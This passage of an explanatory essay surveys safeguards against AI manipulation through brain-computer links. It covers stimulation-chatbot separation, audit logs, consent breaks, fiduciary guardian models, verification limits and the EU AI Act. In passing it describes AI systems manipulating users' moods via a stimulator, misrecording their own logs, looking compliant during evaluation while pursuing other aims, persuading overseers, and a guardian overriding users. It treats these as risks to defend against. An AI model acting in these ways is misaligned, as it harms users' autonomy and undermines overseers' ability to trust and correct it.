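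One compromise is to send an outside AI a compressed summary of the brain signal instead of the recording, but a summary can reveal more than its designers intended. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested summaries from models trained for an unrelated task. A second program correctly identified the person behind a summary 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Bindra did not test whether the summaries also revealed mood.

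A further step, so far only proposed, would be to separate the AI that talks from the system that stimulates. A simple controller would run the stimulator on a doctor's settings, with no access to the conversation. The talking AI could neither trigger a pulse nor read the brain signals, so it couldn't combine a well-timed mood with a well-chosen message. The drawback is that the stimulator couldn't use helpful context, such as evidence that its user was grieving and not relapsing into depression.

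The separation could also fail when the two systems aren't connected, because both interact with the same person. Scangos's implant, for example, responded to activity in the patient's amygdala. If a chatbot learned that alarming remarks tended to put its user in a better mood moments later, it could use them to set off the stimulator, even without any information about the implant. A random delay would help here too.

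Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the separation has to extend to the chips. A single device may contain processors and memory controllers from several companies, and one compromised part could read another's data or covertly bias its output. They want engineers to restrict what each part can access and verify the communication between parts.

### Records, breaks and the power to stop

A user can't see stimulation, but a log can record every pulse, along with the decoder's estimate, the software version and what was on the screen. An outside auditor could then find patterns that no user would notice. Suppose a mood implant is active for 5% of the time its user spends online. If the stimulation is unrelated to what the user is viewing, it should coincide with about 20 of 400 sponsored pages, and the count would rarely exceed 30 by chance. An auditor who found 40 would have good reason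 to investigate. The explanation might still be innocent, for example if shopping excited the user and the excitement triggered the treatment.

Logs should also record what the decoder detected before a language model turned it into fluent text. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) describes how a model might receive only a pattern associated with frustration. From the context, the model could interpret this as a request for help, a wish to change tasks or a complaint about pain. The final sentence would sound equally confident in each case, and only the decoder's record would show how much of it the model had added.

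Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose monitoring that both users and regulators can inspect. A log this complete would be extremely sensitive. It would also combine the brain data and the conversation that the previous safeguards try to keep apart, so an independent auditor should probably hold the combined version. The system could also record its own activity inaccurately, which is a reason to have separate hardware record the pulses.

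Scheduled breaks from the link address the risk that a device will change whether its user wants to stop using it. The user agrees to the dates in advance. On each date, someone switches off the link, waits for its effects to fade, and asks whether the user still consents. The user could also postpone major decisions, such as taking out a large loan, until the next break. Doctors have done something similar in individual cases, such as when they asked the Dutch patient to choose with his stimulator off, but nobody has tested such breaks as a routine safeguard for an AI.

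How long a break should last depends on how the influence works. A mood caused by an electrode can fade within minutes, but what someone has learned through neurofeedback can outlast any practical break. In that case, a record of what the user wanted before the link began would help. Breaks can also be painful or dangerous, and they would not suit people like Margaret, who decide better with their device on.

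Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest an alternative called dynamic consent, in which the AI pauses and explains itself whenever it detects that the user is confused or under pressure. This would interrupt people less often, but unlike a safeguard triggered by a set date, it relies on the AI to judge when its own user's consent is sound.

Someone other than the user could also have the power to stop the link. Doctors already change the device settings of patients who have become manic and refuse help, and a user could name a friend or relative to raise the alarm. The main weakness is that this person has to notice something wrong. They may also have their own interests, or the AI could persuade them. It would therefore be safer to let them pause the link but not control it. If suddenly stopping a treatment would be dangerous, pausing could mean returning to a basic setting that the user and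 doctor had approved.

A remote stop button needs a network connection, but Schroder and colleagues recommend having as few of these as possible. They consider remote attacks more dangerous than physical ones, and cite a 2011 demonstration in which researchers took control of an insulin pump from a distance. A stop button that works only within a few metres would be safer, but a relative in another city couldn't use it.

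### An AI with a duty to its user

A second AI could do the watching, and this is the centre of the proposal by Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany. They want to make AI models that interpret brain signals into fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, whom the law requires to act for another person because they hold power that the other person can't easily check. The proposal adapts three traditional duties:

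- Loyalty means never putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's, and disclosing anything that might compromise this. A travel assistant that earned commission from a hotel would have to reveal it and could not let it affect its advice.
- Care means competent design, testing and monitoring. It also includes actively supporting the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible, and sharing it only with informed consent and for agreed purposes.

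Developers would build these duties into a system by first turning them into written rules, such as a ban on sharing brain data without consent. One model would decode the user's signals and propose actions. A separate guardian model would check every proposed action and data transfer against the rules, and block or redirect any that broke them. For example, if an advertiser asked for the user's EEG, the guardian should block the request. Both models would run inside an environment that limited what data they could reach.

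Experts in ethics, medicine and law would train the guardian by scoring its decisions in simulated cases. It could also learn from examples of how human doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information. Testers would then try to trick it, perhaps by posing as the user and asking for the raw recordings. After release, the system would keep comparing what it had decoded with what the user then deliberately did. If the two diverged, it would recalibrate and give more weight to conscious signals.

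Nobody has yet built this kind of guardian for a brain link, although chatbots that refuse harmful requests are a partial precedent. Speed may be a problem, since a guardian for a robotic arm would have to make its checks within milliseconds on limited hardware.

It is harder to say what loyalty requires when the user and the guardian disagree. Suppose a user wants to give their recordings to a researcher whom the guardian rates as untrustworthy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prefer a warning to a refusal, and want users to be able to overrule the system. That seems right for a user whose judgement is intact, but a user whom the link has made reckless could dismiss the warning too. If the guardian may ignore users whenever it rates them as reckless, the AI has become the controlling partner. A scheduled break would at least let users decide in advance which warnings they want to be able to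 overrule.

### Can anyone verify that a model is loyal?

Some duties are easy to check because engineers can turn them into precise rules. For example, an inspector can examine a device's connections and code to establish that raw recordings never leave it. Loyalty is much harder to check because it depends on why the system made a recommendation as well as what it recommended.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system obeys a rule, for the most sensitive cases. Bindra's experiments show how such a proof can be correct and still miss what matters. The models in question read EEG and worked out which movement a person was imagining. Let *m*(*x*) be the scores that a model gives each movement for a signal *x*, and let *δ* be a small disturbance no larger than *ε*. The certificate guarantees that

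‖*m*(*x* + *δ*) − *m*(*x*)‖ ≤ *Lε*,

where *L* is a measure of how sensitive the model can be. In words, a small change in the signal can move the scores only so far. But suppose the guarantee allows a movement of ten points, and "left hand" is ahead of "right hand" by one point. The scores can then stay within the guarantee while the answer changes from left to right. For one widely used decoder, deliberately chosen disturbances reduced accuracy by 25.7%, yet the certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. If a proof about a simple decoder can miss wrong answers, a proof of loyalty seems a long way off.

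Auditors could instead test the system. If they try 3,000 varied situations and find no breach, they can be about 95% confident that breaches happen less than once in 1,000 similar situations. A system that acts 300 times a day could still have a breach every three or four days. The result also holds only if the system behaves the same in use as in tests, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to look compliant during evaluation and then pursue something else.

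A guardian helps most if it makes different mistakes from the model it watches. Suppose the model proposes something disloyal in 2% of cases, and the guardian misses 5% of those proposals. A disloyal proposal then gets through in one case in 1,000. But if the two models learned from the same data and share blind spots, the guardian might miss half of the disloyal proposals, and one would get through in every 100 cases.

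The company's incentives are easier to check than the model's loyalty. An auditor can find out what behaviour the developers rewarded, who pays the company and whether it earns more when users stay connected longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that technical safeguards are not enough, and would add independent review boards, legal remedies and changes to how companies operate. They suggest, for example, that a separate trust hold the brain data, with a duty to users and none to shareholders. These measures would remove some of the reasons for making a model disloyal, though they wouldn't prove that it was loyal.

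### What the law forbids

Furnari and colleagues divide laws about influence into two kinds. Threshold-based laws prohibit influence only when it is strong or harmful enough to count as, for example, "unfair" or "undue". Feature-based laws regulate a particular feature of the influence, such as secrecy, no matter how strong the influence is. American rules requiring political advertisements to name whoever paid for them are feature-based.

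Threshold-based laws can cover unforeseen methods. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, ordered Epic Games to pay $245 million over a design that made accidental purchases in *Fortnite* very easy. But a court or regulator usually decides whether an influence crossed the threshold after it has happened, and Furnari and colleagues think that is too late for an influence as lasting and hard to notice as neurofeedback.

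Feature-based laws can act earlier, but they must target the right feature. Disclosure doesn't help people who overlook it. In one study that Furnari and colleagues cite, only about 10% of readers noticed that a labelled article was sponsored. For a brain link, banning stimulation timed to match advertisements might protect users better than a notice, and an auditor could check compliance from the logs.

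The fiduciary proposal would also strengthen an existing threshold-based law. In the United States, a contract can be void if one side used undue influence, which normally requires unfair persuasion plus either domination or a relationship of trust. When a fiduciary profits from a deal with the person it serves, the law presumes undue influence. If brain-link companies were fiduciaries, a customer who bought something through the link would start with a much stronger case.

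The European Union's AI Act combines the two kinds of law. Its ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, set out four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
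2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition concerns features, and the last two set thresholds. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

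The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, gives machine-brain interfaces as an example of technology that could make manipulation easier, because they allow more control over the stimuli that reach a person. It also covers techniques that people know about but can't resist, so it would suit electrical brain stimulation better than a ban on hidden techniques alone would. The guidelines add the example of a game whose headgear secretly trains players' brains to reveal bank details.

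The ban also partly covers drift, because it can apply when an AI learns to manipulate people without anyone intending it. However, the guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. The ban doesn't apply to research before a product reaches the market, and the recital says it should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as treatment given with the patient's explicit consent.

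The requirement of significant harm leaves the biggest gap. This ban would probably allow an implant to lift someone's mood during a sales pitch for a slightly overpriced phone, though doing so might still violate Douglas's right against mental interference. Under the recital, harms can accumulate over time, so a long series of such sales might qualify, but proving it would require the logs.

### Which safeguards cover which routes

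In the table, "blocks" means a safeguard stops most influence by that route if it works as intended, "limits" means it makes the influence weaker or harder to achieve, and "exposes" means it helps people discover the influence.

| Safeguard | Stimulation that changes moods or wishes | Neurofeedback that trains preferences | Persuasion guided by brain signals | Acting before the user decides | Status in late 2026 |
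|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only link | Blocks | No effect | No effect | No effect | In use |
| Hardware limits on stimulation | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | In use, though some limits are only in software |
| Deliberate signal before decoding | No effect | Limits | Limits | Blocks | Keyword tested live in one person |
| Processing on the device | No effect | Limits | Limits | No effect | Partly in use |
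| Separate talking and stimulating systems | Limits | Limits | Blocks | No effect | Proposed |
| Logs with an outside auditor | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Proposed in this form |
| Scheduled periods off the link | Limits | Little effect, because learning lasts | Limits | No effect | Used in individual medical cases |
| Trusted person who can pause the link | Limits | Limits, if they notice | Limits, if they notice | Limits | Doctors already intervene |
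| Guardian model with fiduciary duties | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Proposed |
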